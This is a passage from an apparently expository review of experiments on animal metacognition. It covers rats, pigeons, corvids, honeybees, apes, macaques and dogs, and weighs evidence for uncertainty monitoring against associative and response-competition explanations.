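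The difference in accuracy is also odd. On the hardest noises, the rats were right about 75% of the time when they chose the test and slightly under 50% of the time when they had to take it. If they were right on 75% of the tests they wanted to take and guessed on the 43% they would have declined, they should have scored 0.57 × 75% + 0.43 × 50%, or about 64%, on forced trials. To score 50%, they would have had to be right on about 17% of the tests they would have declined, which is much worse than guessing. Uncertainty alone can't explain that. The likelier causes are chance variation in a small set of trials or some disturbance when the usual second hole stayed dark.

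Putanumonit proposes that the rats sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and learned to decline after a medium one. This explains the declined easy tests, since a rat might mistake a 2.44-second noise for medium but never for long. It does not explain the forced trials, where a rat with three categories should also score about 64% because it would still recognise some of the hardest noises as short or long.

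### Crystal's change of mind

Foote and Crystal had planned to test whether rats, like macaques, would immediately decline the right trials in a new task. Before they did, Smith's group published the 2008 response-strength model, in which declining has the same moderate strength for every stimulus. Crystal describes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019) how the model changed his view of his own data. The model produces both standard signs and requires a rat to learn only that declining always brings some food, and nothing about medium noises.

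Crystal thinks the same model can also predict how Hampton's macaques behaved, including on trials with no sample, if the strength of a fading memory replaces the response strengths. He now argues that researchers should start by assuming that an animal has working memory, associative learning and other ordinary abilities, and add metacognition only if those abilities together cannot produce the data. He also wants researchers who believe in animal metacognition to write explicit models of it, so that they can test the two kinds of model against each other. It may be hard to decide between them from choices alone, since both kinds fitted the macaque Murph's choices almost equally well.

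### Hearing the noise again

Foote and Crystal then tried to design an experiment whose results the response-strength model could not explain. *Play It Again*, Foote's 2010 doctoral thesis, describes the method. After the noise, a rat had to take the test at once on some trials and had to hear the same noise again first on others. On the remaining trials it could choose. Hearing the noise again earned one pellet, because the rats would otherwise have preferred to get to the test sooner.

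Foote assumed that a rat is sometimes in a poor state to judge, and that hearing the noise again does not improve that state. If the rat can tell when it is in a poor state, it will ask for a repeat mainly at those times. It should then do worse after repeats it chooses than after forced repeats, which come in good and poor states alike. Foote expected the response-strength model to predict no difference between the two.

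Seven of the eight rats learned the task well enough for the main test. On difficult noises, they were right about five percentage points less often after repeats they chose than after forced ones (*p* = 0.005). But they asked to hear difficult noises again on 67% of trials and easy ones on 64%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Foote suggests that the pellet for repeating may have hidden a real preference.

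Foote also searched 282,240 combinations of settings for the response-strength model that came closest to the rats' results. The best combination produced no difference in accuracy between chosen and forced repeats. Foote concludes in the thesis that rats have metacognition.

But an animal without metacognition can show that difference. Suppose the simulated animal with a noisy impression *x* answers from the average of its two impressions when a stimulus is repeated. It has no good or poor states and doesn't judge its own performance. The true value is 0.5, and the animal asks for a repeat when its first impression is within 0.385 of the boundary at 0. It is right 76% of the time when it has to perceive every stimulus twice, but only 70% of the time after repeats it has chosen, because the first impression was then close to the boundary and pulls the average towards it.

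If it answered from the second impression alone, it would be right 69% of the time in both cases. The model that best fitted Foote's rats gave no weight to one of the two hearings, which may be why it showed no difference. Foote's result is therefore weaker evidence of monitoring than the thesis suggests.

Foote and Crystal were more cautious when they published the work in 2012, writing that the mixed results called into question the earlier findings of metacognition in rats. Templer adds that fewer than half the rats were more accurate after forced repeats than after chosen ones, and that they might still have learned to associate medium noises with one of the holes.

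### Remembering a smell

Templer, Keith Lee and Aidan Preston tested nine rats' memory for smells in a 2017 study. According to KPBS (2017), the smells were cinnamon, thyme, coffee and paprika. A rat smelled one of them in a cup, waited, and then had to find the same smell among four cups. A right choice earned a whole Froot Loop, a piece of sweetened cereal, and a wrong one earned nothing. Before reaching the four cups, the rat could skip the test by going to a marked cup that always held a quarter of a Froot Loop.

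The payoffs have the same weakness as in 2007. A rat that has completely forgotten the smell finds it one time in four, so a guess is worth a quarter of a Froot Loop on average. But these rats did decline, and WGBH's *From Rats to Humans, a Brain Knows When It Can't Remember* (2017) reports that they generally avoided guessing, which could leave them with nothing. Even a moderate dislike of risk would be enough to make them decline. A rat as averse to risk as those Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled would decline whenever its chance of success was below about 53%.

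The rats were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Templer, Lee and Preston then changed the procedure in three ways to see whether the rats would still decline sensibly. They left out the sample, so there was nothing to remember; gave extra samples, which should strengthen the memory; and made the wait longer or shorter than usual.

All nine rats declined when the memory should have been weak or absent and tended to take the test when it should have been strong. The extra samples, like the second showing of the raisins to Templer's macaques, make it unlikely that the rats declined tests just because the tests were unfamiliar. But an observer could also notice each change, such as a missing smell or a longer wait, so a rat could pass all three tests by following one rule about how much it had smelled and how long ago. That rule would have been hard to learn from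 ordinary trials, though, if they all had one sample and similar waits.

Templer concludes that the rats internally assessed how strong their memories were. In Crystal's version of the response-strength model, the animal also responds to a private cue. Its tendency to decline stays constant while its memory fades, so it declines when the memory is too weak to compete. Templer and Crystal could therefore agree about what the rats were responding to and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition.

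Yuki and Okanoya, also in 2017, tested rats' memory for places. When the experimenters had shown them no place to remember, the rats declined tests that offered six choices but not tests that offered two. Payoffs may again be part of the reason, since a guess succeeds half the time with two choices but only a sixth of the time with six. Templer notes that this result came from only two rats in a single transfer test.

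### How long a rat will wait

Each trial in a decline test gives the experimenter an answer or a refusal, but not both. The animal may also refuse because it is tired or distracted, regardless of its confidence. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues avoided the first problem by letting rats answer and then choose whether to wait for the reward or start a new trial. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) made this a continuous measure in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* by recording how long a rat was willing to wait. Cai and colleagues later used the same idea with macaques.

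Ten rats each sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. If the rat had chosen correctly, water came after an unpredictable delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it had chosen wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat eventually gave up and started another trial. On 10% to 15% of correct trials the experimenters withheld the water to measure how long the rat would wait when it was right.

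Lak and colleagues worked out how long a rat should wait. Let *C* be its confidence, meaning the chance that it chose correctly given what it smelled. The longer the water fails to come, the less likely it is that the choice was right. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of τ = 1.5 seconds, a rat that starts out 90% sure should be only about 55% sure after three seconds with no water. It should leave when the rate at which it expects water from waiting falls below κ, the rate it could earn by moving on. This gives a best waiting time of

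*W* = τ × ln{[*C*/(1 − *C*)] × [(1 − κτ)/(κτ)]}.

For example, if the rat could earn a drop every 15 seconds elsewhere, κτ is 0.1. It should wait about 3.3 seconds when guessing, 6.6 seconds when 90% sure and 10.2 seconds when 99% sure.

The rats' choices were hardly better than chance when they gave up waiting early and nearly always right when they waited longest. Among trials with the same moderately difficult mixture, they were also more accurate when they waited longer. They sniffed for about the same time whatever the mixture, so they had little chance to use their own slowness as a cue. A later study of rats, *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, also found that waiting time reflected confidence much better than reaction time did.

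The most informative result is that the rats waited longer for easier mixtures when they were right but less long for them when they were wrong. A rat that had learned how long to wait for each mixture would have waited equally long whether it was right or wrong.

The simulated animal shows why confidence behaves this way. When the true value is 0.5, the animal's impression is on average 1.0 from the boundary on correct answers and 0.64 on errors. When the true value is 2, which is easier, the distances are 2.1 and 0.37. An easy stimulus seldom leads to an error, and when it does, the impression usually falls just on the wrong side of the boundary.

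This rules out simple habits tied to the stimulus more firmly than any of the decline tests on rats. But the simulated animal still has only an impression of the stimulus. Lak and colleagues argue that the rats' waits make sense only if the rats take into account the probability that their choice was correct. In this task, that probability equals the probability that water will come at the port the rat chose. A rat could track the probability of water without representing that it had made a judgement that might be wrong.

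### Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex

Kepecs and colleagues had found neurons that signalled confidence in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. Lak and colleagues tested whether rats needed this region to judge their confidence. They implanted thin tubes in nine rats and, on some days, used them to inject muscimol, the drug that Miyamoto and colleagues used to silence patches of macaque cortex.

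In the four rats whose tubes reached the right place, the drug did not make choices less accurate, and it reliably changed the average wait in only one rat. But waiting time became a much weaker predictor of whether a choice was correct, because the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors. A rat that had become impatient or less thirsty would have waited less in both cases.

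The misplaced tubes served as a further check. In two rats the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and their choices became less accurate. In three others the tubes were too far to the side, and the drug affected neither choices nor waiting.

This separates a rat's choices from its use of confidence, much as the experiments on macaques did. It does not show that the orbitofrontal cortex monitors the choice. Lak and colleagues think it likely that other areas compute the choice and the confidence together, and that the orbitofrontal cortex uses the result to predict the reward from waiting. They still call this a second-order process. If the region only predicts reward, its signal might represent the expected water, and losing it would disrupt waiting just as much.

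Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, looked for a more abstract signal. They reasoned that a confidence signal fit for metacognition should be the same whichever sense supplies the evidence and should guide more than one kind of behaviour, and they found neurons with these properties in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Because the signal is shared across senses, it cannot be an impression of a particular smell or sound, which takes this result a step beyond the simulated animal. But an expectation of reward would also be shared across senses.

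### Looking back and asking for hints

Researchers have also tested whether rodents look for information they lack, with mixed results. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023), rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required information found there than in a simpler task that did not. This is weak evidence of monitoring, because the rats may have learned by rote to look back in one task and not in the other. Basile and colleagues tested this possibility in macaques.

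Another 2023 experiment, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, gave four rats the chance to get information they would need later. None did so adaptively. Four rats are too few to settle the matter, and according to the paper, early experiments on pigeons also failed before later ones with different tasks succeeded.

In the latest study, *Information-seeking behavior in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discriminations*, Goto and Hataji (2026) trained six mice to tell pictures apart on a touchscreen. A mouse could touch its answer directly or first request a hint that marked the right picture.

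The mice used the hints well, especially when the pictures were hard to tell apart. In one of the two experiments they also requested more hints as the task became harder, which looks like uncertainty monitoring. But they often requested a hint when the right answer was already visible, and they did not consistently request more when the two pictures were identical and only a hint could reveal the answer.

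Goto suggests that past learning and competition between the possible responses shaped the mice's choices. A mouse that has often earned food after touching the hint icon may find the icon attractive even when it has no use for a hint. The identical pictures may have made mice less likely to ask for one. If both were copies of a picture that had earned food before, the mouse would have had two attractive pictures to touch, and may have touched one before asking for a hint.

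## Pigeons, crows, jays and honeybees

The two standard signs of metacognition come partly from a pigeon experiment that Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth published in 1999, though the pigeons did not reliably show them.

### Pigeons that had to decide first

*Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019) describes a test in which a pigeon pecked a sample picture, waited, and then had to find the same picture among three. A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong one led to a time-out, and declining the test earned three pellets. A pigeon that had forgotten the sample would be right one time in three, so a guess earned two pellets on average. Unlike the rats that later judged noises, these pigeons had a good reason to decline when they were unsure.

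When the decline option appeared together with the three pictures, the pigeons declined more often after longer waits, and some were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take. But according to *Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012), this advantage did not grow with the wait, although longer waits should weaken more memories and so give the pigeons more tests to avoid. Inman and Shettleworth then made the pigeons decide before the pictures appeared, as Hampton did with macaques two years later. No pigeon was clearly more accurate on the tests it chose. Response competition would explain the difference, because it can occur only when the pictures are present.

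Jennifer Sutton and Shettleworth tried again in 2008, first confirming that pigeons preferred 12 pellets to 5 when the 12 were likely to come and switched to the 5 when they were not. They then used the same amounts in a memory test, so that a bird would earn more on average by declining whenever its chance of being right was below 5/12, or about 42%. When the birds had to decide before the test, they still did not decline more often after long waits. In another experiment the pigeons judged their answers after giving them. A few birds sometimes behaved as if they were monitoring their memories, but the group did not.

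This failure is also difficult for associative explanations. A pigeon could have earned more food just by learning that it tends to fail tests after a long wait, and pigeons learn cues well. J. David Smith's group argued in 2009 that if reward learning alone produced the standard signs of metacognition, pigeons should show them easily.

Adams and Santi weakened that argument in 2011 by finding part of the pattern in pigeons. Their birds judged whether a light had lasted two seconds or eight, and could decline the test for half the usual food. At first the birds were no more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. After much more training, they were more accurate on chosen tests, and two birds also declined more often when they had to wait ten seconds. Iwasaki and colleagues point out that the extra training gave the birds time to learn that declining brings more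 food after a long wait. Reward learning may therefore produce the pattern in pigeons, but slowly.

### Pigeons that did not study

In 2009 William Roberts and colleagues tested whether pigeons would seek information they needed for a test. A bird could peck a triangle to see a red or green sample for five seconds before choosing between a red key and a green one, or peck a circle to go straight to the choice. Pigeons were right about 90% of the time after seeing the sample, but could only guess without it. The pigeons chose to see the sample on about 20% of trials at first, and on almost none after ten sessions.

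Zentall and Stagner (2010), in *Pigeons prefer conditional stimuli over their absence*, objected that looking at the sample also delayed the food. In a common model of impatience, food delayed by *t* seconds is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) as much as immediate food. Seeing the sample is then worth 0.9/(1 + 5*k*) and skipping it is worth 0.5, so a bird should skip the sample if *k* is above 0.16. Such a bird values food five seconds away less than 56% as much as immediate food, which is not extreme for a pigeon.

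Roberts's own data fit the objection. The birds chose the sample about half the time when pecking the circle also led to a five-second wait, and strongly preferred the sample when the wait was 7.5 seconds. They drifted back to guessing when the wait was removed. In a later experiment, Roberts and colleagues made the birds peck a side key 20 times to answer, and added a delay for birds that answered without looking. The five pigeons that could get useful information from an extra peck made it on 87.5% of trials, compared with 31% for five control birds, for which the peck revealed nothing useful.

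These pigeons learned to get information, but this is not evidence that they monitored what they knew, because they never knew the answer without looking and so looking was the right choice on every trial. A test of monitoring has to include trials on which the animal already knows the answer and can choose not to look.

Pigeons also choose signals that are of no use to them. Gipson and colleagues (2009) gave 16 pigeons a choice between two keys. One led to food on half the trials, and its colour showed immediately whether food would come. The other led to food on three quarters of the trials, but its colour did not show whether food would come. Thirteen of the 16 preferred the first key, although they could not act on the information. Roberts and colleagues suggest that their birds may also have been drawn to signals that had been paired with food.

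### Hints for a learned sequence

Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that the usual memory test is too demanding for pigeons. The sample changes on every trial, so a bird has to remember the latest one and distinguish it from earlier ones. That may leave too little working memory for monitoring, just as a memory load made Smith's macaques decline trials less often.

In a 2013 study, four pigeons learned to peck three pictures in an order that stayed the same for many sessions. On half the trials, they could peck an icon for a hint showing the next picture, but using a hint could lower the chance of food to as little as 50%. Two of the birds asked for more hints when a sequence was new than after practice, and they asked for fewer as their unaided accuracy rose.

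The hint icon appeared beside the pictures, so response competition could explain this result. In a 2018 experiment, the four pigeons instead chose between a trial with hints and one without before any pictures appeared. They first pecked a start icon that indicated whether the coming sequence was familiar or new. Two of the four chose hints significantly more often before new sequences, and one of them did so from the earliest sessions.

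The birds had learned about the start icons and the hint icons in separate phases, so they could not have memorised which to combine. But the start icon was a public cue, so a pigeon might have learned that one start icon tends to precede errors and that the hint icon tends to precede success, and combined the two without consulting its memory of the sequence. A stricter test would use the same start icon for sequences the bird knows well and sequences it knows badly.

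### Judging an answer after giving it

Birds do better on metacognition tests when they can judge an answer they have already given. In 2011 Nakamura and colleagues had six pigeons and three bantams choose one of four images and then bet on their answer by choosing one of two icons. The safe icon earned a reward a third of the time whatever the answer, and the risky icon earned one only if the answer was right. Eight of the nine birds chose the safe icon more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and some still did so with images they had not seen before.

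Goto and Watanabe (2012), in *Large-billed crows (Corvus macrorhynchos) have retrospective but not prospective metamemory*, found the same division in crows. After a memory test, the crows chose an option with a lower chance of reward more often when they had answered wrongly. When they had to choose before the test whether to take it, they declined more often after long waits than after short ones. Iwasaki and colleagues note that the crows could have used the length of the wait as a cue to decline.

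After answering, the crows may have relied on how slowly they had chosen, as Kornell's macaques could have, or on how well the picture had matched their memory. Alternatively, they may monitor their memories but be unable to gauge them until they see a picture, much as people sometimes don't realize they remember a face until they see it.

### Corvids that watch and search

Jays hide food and steal each other's stores, so keeping track of where food went matters to them. In 2014 Watanabe, Grodzinski and Clayton let western scrub-jays watch either of two people who hid food at the same time. One person had four open cups to choose from, and the other had only one. According to Scientific American, the jays spent more time watching the person with four cups.

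Watching that person was more useful, and the jays had to choose whom to watch before they needed the information. But a jay could make this choice by tracking that the food might end up in any of four cups, without considering that it would later not know where the food was.

In *Hint-seeking behaviour of western scrub-jays in a metacognition task*, Watanabe and Clayton (2016) tested the birds on the tubes task first used with apes. The jays looked into the two tubes more often when they had not seen the food go in, when they had to wait, and when they had seen the food move from one tube to the other. Watanabe and Clayton think the last result favours metacognition, because the jays did not simply go where they had last seen the food. The result could also come from competition between the tubes, since both had recently held food and may have attracted the jays.

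*Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)* (Lambert and Osvath, 2020) reports that ravens looked inside tubes whether or not they needed to. Five ravens each had 96 trials with three tubes. A raven chose a tube by pecking a button above it and had to lower its head to look inside, so the researchers could easily tell looking from choosing.

| What the raven had to go on | Trials with a look | Looks per trial |
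|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a barrier hid the food going in | 98% | 2.22 |
| The sound of each tube being shaken | 94% | 2.53 |
| Two transparent, empty tubes | 95% | 1.34 |
| Sight of the food going in | 93% | 1.47 |

A bird that does not know where the food is needs two looks on average to find it. A bird that knows needs none, or one if it checks. The ravens looked about as often as a bird that searches when it does not know and checks when it does. When they had seen the food go in, they usually looked once, into the right tube, so they had been paying attention.

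This counts against response competition, which predicts that a bird strongly drawn to one tube will choose it immediately. Lambert and Osvath consider a "passport effect", named after travellers who check for a passport they know they packed. Checking took little effort and the food was good. Ravens also make false caches, pretending to hide food while a rival watches, so a raven may have learned that food is not always where it seemed to go. However, on about one trial in nine, the typical raven chose a tube after seeing that it was empty, which fits poorly with careful checking.

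### Seven Eurasian jays

The most detailed recent results on birds come from Loconsole and colleagues, who tested seven Eurasian jays on 88 trials each. On each trial, a jay could track food hidden under shuffled red cups or decline and take a lesser food from a blue cup. Half the trials had one shuffle and half had three or four. The odds of declining were about 5.6 times as high on the trials with more shuffles. The accuracy figures below cover only the trials on which the jay lifted a red cup.

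| Jay | Right, easy | Declined, easy | Right, hard | Declined, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolcinea | 95% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| Jaylo | 86% | 38% | 82% | 75% |
| Poe | 76% | 16% | 80% | 71% |
| Chinook | 88% | 7% | 64% | 43% |
| Homer | 90% | 16% | 42% | 34% |
| Godot | 85% | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| Stuka | 88% | 11% | 34% | 37% |

Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe declined most of the hard trials and did well on the rest, as we would expect if they knew when they had lost track. The other four birds declined fewer and mostly did no better than guessing.

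The blue cup was always available, however, so there were no forced trials and the experiment could not test for the second standard sign. Dolcinea took only 12 hard trials and was right on 10. If she had been made to answer every hard trial, she would have scored about 59% assuming she declined exactly when she had lost track, or about 83% assuming she was good at following cups and declined only because she had seen several shuffles.

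Loconsole and colleagues also compared how often each bird declined with how often it was wrong. Declines made up 90% of Dolcinea's combined declines and errors, but a jay that declined every time by lifting the blue cup would score 100%. The value of the blue cup also differed between birds. Poe chose waxworms over cheese only about two thirds of the time, while the other birds chose their favourite foods over 90% of the time, so Poe gave up little by declining.

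### What a bee's decision to leave is evidence for

Honeybee brains have about a million neurons. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) trained bees to find sugar by its position above or below a visual reference. The choice was harder when the options were closer to the reference. Bees were punished for choosing wrong, but they could leave the chamber without choosing.

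Bees left more often as the choice got harder. In an earlier conference summary, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), Perry and Barron reported that some bees also performed better when they could leave and took longer to leave on harder trials. Four of ten bees also used the option of leaving in a newly learned task. In Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*, Barron suggested that the bees took the test only when they were confident.

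Perry was more cautious in an article for The Conversation, *What bees don't know can help them*. An associative explanation requires the bees to tell hard trials from easy ones and to value them differently. Perry thinks that a brain might compute uncertainty just as simply, and that researchers will not know which explanation is right until they look at the brain.

Later work on bees makes a first-order account quite plausible. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (2023) reports that bees accepted a stimulus quickly when the evidence for it was reliable. After training in which both stimuli sometimes brought reward and sometimes punishment, they rejected more often than they accepted. A bee that lands only when the evidence is good enough will leave a hard trial by default, and it will do the same in a new task because the rule doesn't depend on a particular shape.

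Perry and Barron take the bee result to mean that metacognition does not need a large brain. A sceptic could instead conclude that the standard signs of metacognition are so easy to produce that they are weak evidence in any animal. Suppose the signs would appear in 90% of species that monitor their uncertainty and 10% of those that do not. Seeing them would then multiply the odds of monitoring by nine. If we concluded from the bees that 60% of species without monitoring would show the signs, the multiplier would drop to 1.5.

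But the sceptic has to assume that bees do not monitor anything, and a small brain is a poor reason to assume that, since registering how reliable a signal is may take little computation. The bee result therefore weakens only the tests that bees have passed. It does not weaken the evidence from Hampton's macaques, which chose before the test appeared and after a constant wait, because nobody has shown a bee doing that. It is also not evidence that a bee judges itself to be unsure, since a bee could follow a rule to leave when the evidence is weak without representing itself.

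### Eleven papers pooled

*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) pooled 11 papers on pigeons, rats, large-billed crows and bees, and measured how strongly each animal showed the two standard signs.

The animals declined the hardest trials about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest (95% confidence interval 15 to 44). Their accuracy is more informative, and they were only 6 points more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones (3 to 9). The imaginary subject that declined exactly the tests it had forgotten gained 20 points. Animals that monitor their uncertainty imperfectly would gain less than that, but simpler processes could well produce a six-point gain. Qu and colleagues conclude that the four species can monitor uncertainty, but accept that associative learning might explain the results.

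Results varied across studies far more than chance would predict, and species did not explain the variation. Performance did not track brain weight or neuron count either. With four species and 11 papers, the analysis could easily have missed real differences. It also left out two unpublished studies, one on pigeons and one on rats, because their data were unavailable.

Their figures for information seeking are harder to use. They counted an animal as passing if it succeeded at least once, which gave pass rates of 64% for pigeons, 85% for scrub-jays and 100% for ravens. They then tested whether these rates were above zero, a standard that one animal could meet by luck. The ravens looked on nearly every trial, which their 100% pass rate doesn't reflect. The search for papers on declining also ended in October 2020, so the analysis doesn't cover Eurasian jays. It includes no parrots either.

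### When a species fails

Iwasaki and colleagues argue that researchers should fit the task to the species. The pigeons' impatience with a five-second sample shows how easily a test can measure something other than metacognition. Capuchin monkeys, which often fail where macaques succeed, used the decline response more sensibly when errors became riskier. Hampton says it is unclear why the evidence is much weaker for some species than for others.

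The argument can go too far, because with enough tasks some animals will pass one by luck. If each bird has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of four will pass in 19% of experiments, but two or more will in only 1.4%. In an experiment by Castro and Wasserman, one of four pigeons transferred its information seeking to two new tasks, which is weak evidence. Two of four pigeons passed in each of Iwasaki's experiments, which is stronger evidence and makes it premature to say flatly that pigeons lack metamemory.

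A failure is most informative when the animal has shown that it can do everything else the test requires. Sutton and Shettleworth came close to showing this in pigeons. Their birds could weigh a small reward against an uncertain large one, but they did not decline the test when a long wait had weakened their memories. That is fair evidence that pigeons do not check the strength of a recent memory before a test. A further check would be to use a light to signal, on some trials, that the coming test will be hard. If the birds declined when the light came on but not when their memory was weak, neither the payoffs nor the decline key could explain the failure.

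## Apes, monkeys and dogs that look before they choose

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter designed the tubes task for apes and small children, and it was later given to ravens and scrub-jays. In their 2001 study, an experimenter put a piece of orange into one of two opaque tubes on a platform outside an ape's cage. Sometimes the ape watched, and sometimes a screen hid the tubes while the experimenter put his hand into both so that his movements didn't reveal where the food was. He then pushed the platform to the cage, and the ape got the food if the first tube it touched was the one containing it. Nobody had trained the apes to look inside the tubes before choosing.

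Three chimpanzees and three orangutans always chose the correct tube after watching food go into it. When a screen had blocked their view, they looked into the tubes more often, and they were right 83% of the time if they looked and 45% if they did not. Some tubes had cardboard inside, so looking did not always reveal the food. Children of about two and a half played a similar game with three tubes and a sticker or small toy as the prize. When they had not seen the prize go in, they found it 97% of the time if they looked and 30% if they did not.

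Eleven chimpanzees tested with three tubes were less consistent. Three never looked on the trials when the screen was up, and a few others began looking only after several trials. Call and Carpenter thought this sudden start could reflect either insight or very fast associative learning.

The apes in the first experiment also looked more when they had to wait five seconds before they could reach the tubes. Response competition predicts this, because an ape that cannot yet grab a tube has time to do something else.

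### Searching until the food appears

Apes sometimes chose correctly without seeing the food. Another simple account, in which an animal that does not know where the food is searches until it sees it, does not explain these choices. With two tubes, apes that looked into the empty one first took the other without checking it on 27% of trials. With three tubes, chimpanzees that had found two empty took the third unchecked on 14% of trials, though only two of the eight chimpanzees ever did so.

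These apes may have inferred where the food was, as Call and Carpenter thought, but an ape that simply avoids empty tubes would also have only one tube left to touch. The result is evidence against a rigid search routine, but it doesn't show that the apes considered what they knew.

*Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (Call, 2010) tested the simple accounts more directly with 26 apes of four species. In one experiment, the experimenter hid the food behind a screen and then shook each tube, so that the one with food rattled. An ape that has to see food before choosing should look anyway. Overall, the apes looked about as often as they did without the rattle. But seven of the 16 apes in this experiment had shown in an earlier study that they could find food by sound, and those seven looked less often after hearing the rattle (*p* = 0.023), while the other nine did not. The evidence is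 modest, because the two groups differed reliably only when the tubes lay at an awkward angle. Response competition also predicts the result, since a rattle gives an ape that understands it a reason to reach for one tube.

The awkward angle was meant to make looking harder, since the apes had to lean sideways and strain to see in. They looked 41% less often when they had seen the food go in and 12% less often when they had not, so they mostly gave up looks they did not need.

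In a second experiment the apes always saw the food go in but had to wait between 5 seconds and 2 minutes before choosing. On half the trials small blocks covered the tubes, which let Call measure how much the apes forgot. After longer waits the apes chose less accurately and, if the tubes were open, looked inside more often. A fading memory would also weaken their tendency to reach for the right tube, so response competition could also explain this result. Even after the longest wait, though, the apes usually looked into the right tube first, so they were checking even though they still had some memory of where the food was.

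The third experiment is the hardest to explain by response competition. The experimenter hid either a grape, which the apes liked, or a piece of orange or carrot, which they liked less. The apes looked more often when the food was a grape, whether or not they had seen where it went. Response competition predicts the opposite, because a grape should attract an ape more strongly and make it quicker to grab the tube, leaving less time to look.

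The apes may have enjoyed looking at grapes more than at other food. Call replies that they would then have looked equally often whether or not they had seen the food being hidden. But this assumes that pleasure was the only cause. Response competition could make apes look more when they have not seen the food being hidden, while the pleasure of seeing a grape adds some looks in both conditions. Subias and colleagues also advise caution for this reason.

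### When a look is worth the effort

A simple calculation predicts most of these results. Suppose a look always reveals the food and costs an ape *c* in effort. If *v* is the value of the food and *q* is the chance that the ape would choose wrongly without looking, it gets (1 − *q*)*v* on average by choosing immediately and *v* − *c* by looking first. Looking is therefore worthwhile when

*q* × *v* > *c*.

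With made-up values of 10 for a grape and 4 for a carrot, a look is worth the following amounts:

| What the ape has seen | Chance of error | Grape | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food going in just now | 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The food going in two minutes ago | 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the effort of a look is set at 0.3, the ape should look in every case except when it has just seen a carrot go in. If an awkward angle raises the effort to 0.6, the ape should also stop checking on a grape it has just seen go in, but keep looking in the other four cases. An ape following this rule would look more often for better food and after longer waits. When looking took more effort, it would mainly skip the looks it needed least.

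In this calculation, *q* could be the ape's estimate of the chance that its memory is wrong, or of the chance that the grape is in the other tube. The second estimate is about the tubes, so an ape could use it without registering anything about itself. Call concludes that the apes knew they could be wrong, but leaves open whether they represented their own mental states.

Other experiments reduce the role of food as a lure. Language-trained chimpanzees had to name a food hidden in a box, and they checked the box first when they did not know what it held. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* points out that they named the food at a distance from it, so reaching for it could not compete with looking. Naming might still have competed with looking, since a chimpanzee that has not seen the food has no strong tendency to give any one name and might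 look instead.

Apes also look for tools. According to *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, they searched more when a tool was completely hidden than when part of it was visible. A habit of looking only for food is therefore unlikely to explain their searching, though they may become attracted to tools that bring food.

Apes have done less well when they had to decide before the test began. Suda-King hid two grapes under one of several cups and let orangutans, and later gorillas, take one guaranteed grape instead of choosing a cup. Both species took the guaranteed grape more often when they lacked information about where the two grapes were. But when the experimenter offered the guaranteed grape before the memory test, only one animal in each study used the option sensibly.

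### Macaques with a single trial

In 2004, Hampton and two colleagues gave rhesus macaques the tubes task with four tubes. Most of the monkeys chose without looking inside when they had watched the food go in, and often looked first when they had not.

Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, gave each of 120 rhesus macaques one trial, so that none could learn during the experiment. An experimenter laid two tubes on the ground in a V, so that a monkey could check both from the point of the V, and appeared to put food into one of them. Monkeys that had seen the food go in tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to the point of the V and peer in.

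Other monkeys saw a single tube with no opening in the middle, so they could learn nothing by going to the centre. They rarely went there, even when they had not seen which end the food went into. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* takes this to mean that the monkeys knew looking there would not help.

A less demanding explanation is that monkeys may like to look into openings and do so unless something attracts them more. A monkey that has seen the food go in is drawn to that end, and a monkey facing the single tube has no central opening to look into. Only a monkey that has two tubes and has not seen the food go in would then go to the centre. The experiment rules out learning during the test, but not this kind of response competition.

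*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) helps with that second problem. The study varied the effort of looking and the quality of the food, much as Call had. When looking took more effort, the monkeys mainly cut back on looks they did not need. Better food did not make them look less, contrary to what response competition predicts. Unlike some apes, the macaques kept checking even when they could have worked out where the food was by elimination. However, their task had four tubes, and gorillas given four tubes also failed to stop early.

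Lemurs of three species showed no sign of metacognition in the tubes task. They may not have paid attention to the hiding, or may not have understood the transparent tubes that the experimenters used in trials where looking was unnecessary. Looking may also have been so easy that the lemurs had no reason to look only when they needed to.

### Dogs at a box and at a fence

The first results with dogs were negative. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Michael Tomasello gave ten dogs two boxes, each with a window on one side and a lever on the other. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020), the dogs rarely checked the window before pressing a lever. When they had not seen the food go in, they checked no more often than when they had, and did no better than guessing.

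McMahon and colleagues taught dogs that food was always under the one box with a white side. When the experimenters turned the boxes so that the white side faced away, no dog walked round to find it. In a second experiment, dogs could approach either a person who would point to the correct one of three boxes or a person who stood with her back turned. They chose the helpful person on 65% of trials, and on those trials found the food 73% of the time. A random guess among three boxes succeeds a third of the time, so the dogs could have learned to prefer the helpful person just because that choice led to food more often.

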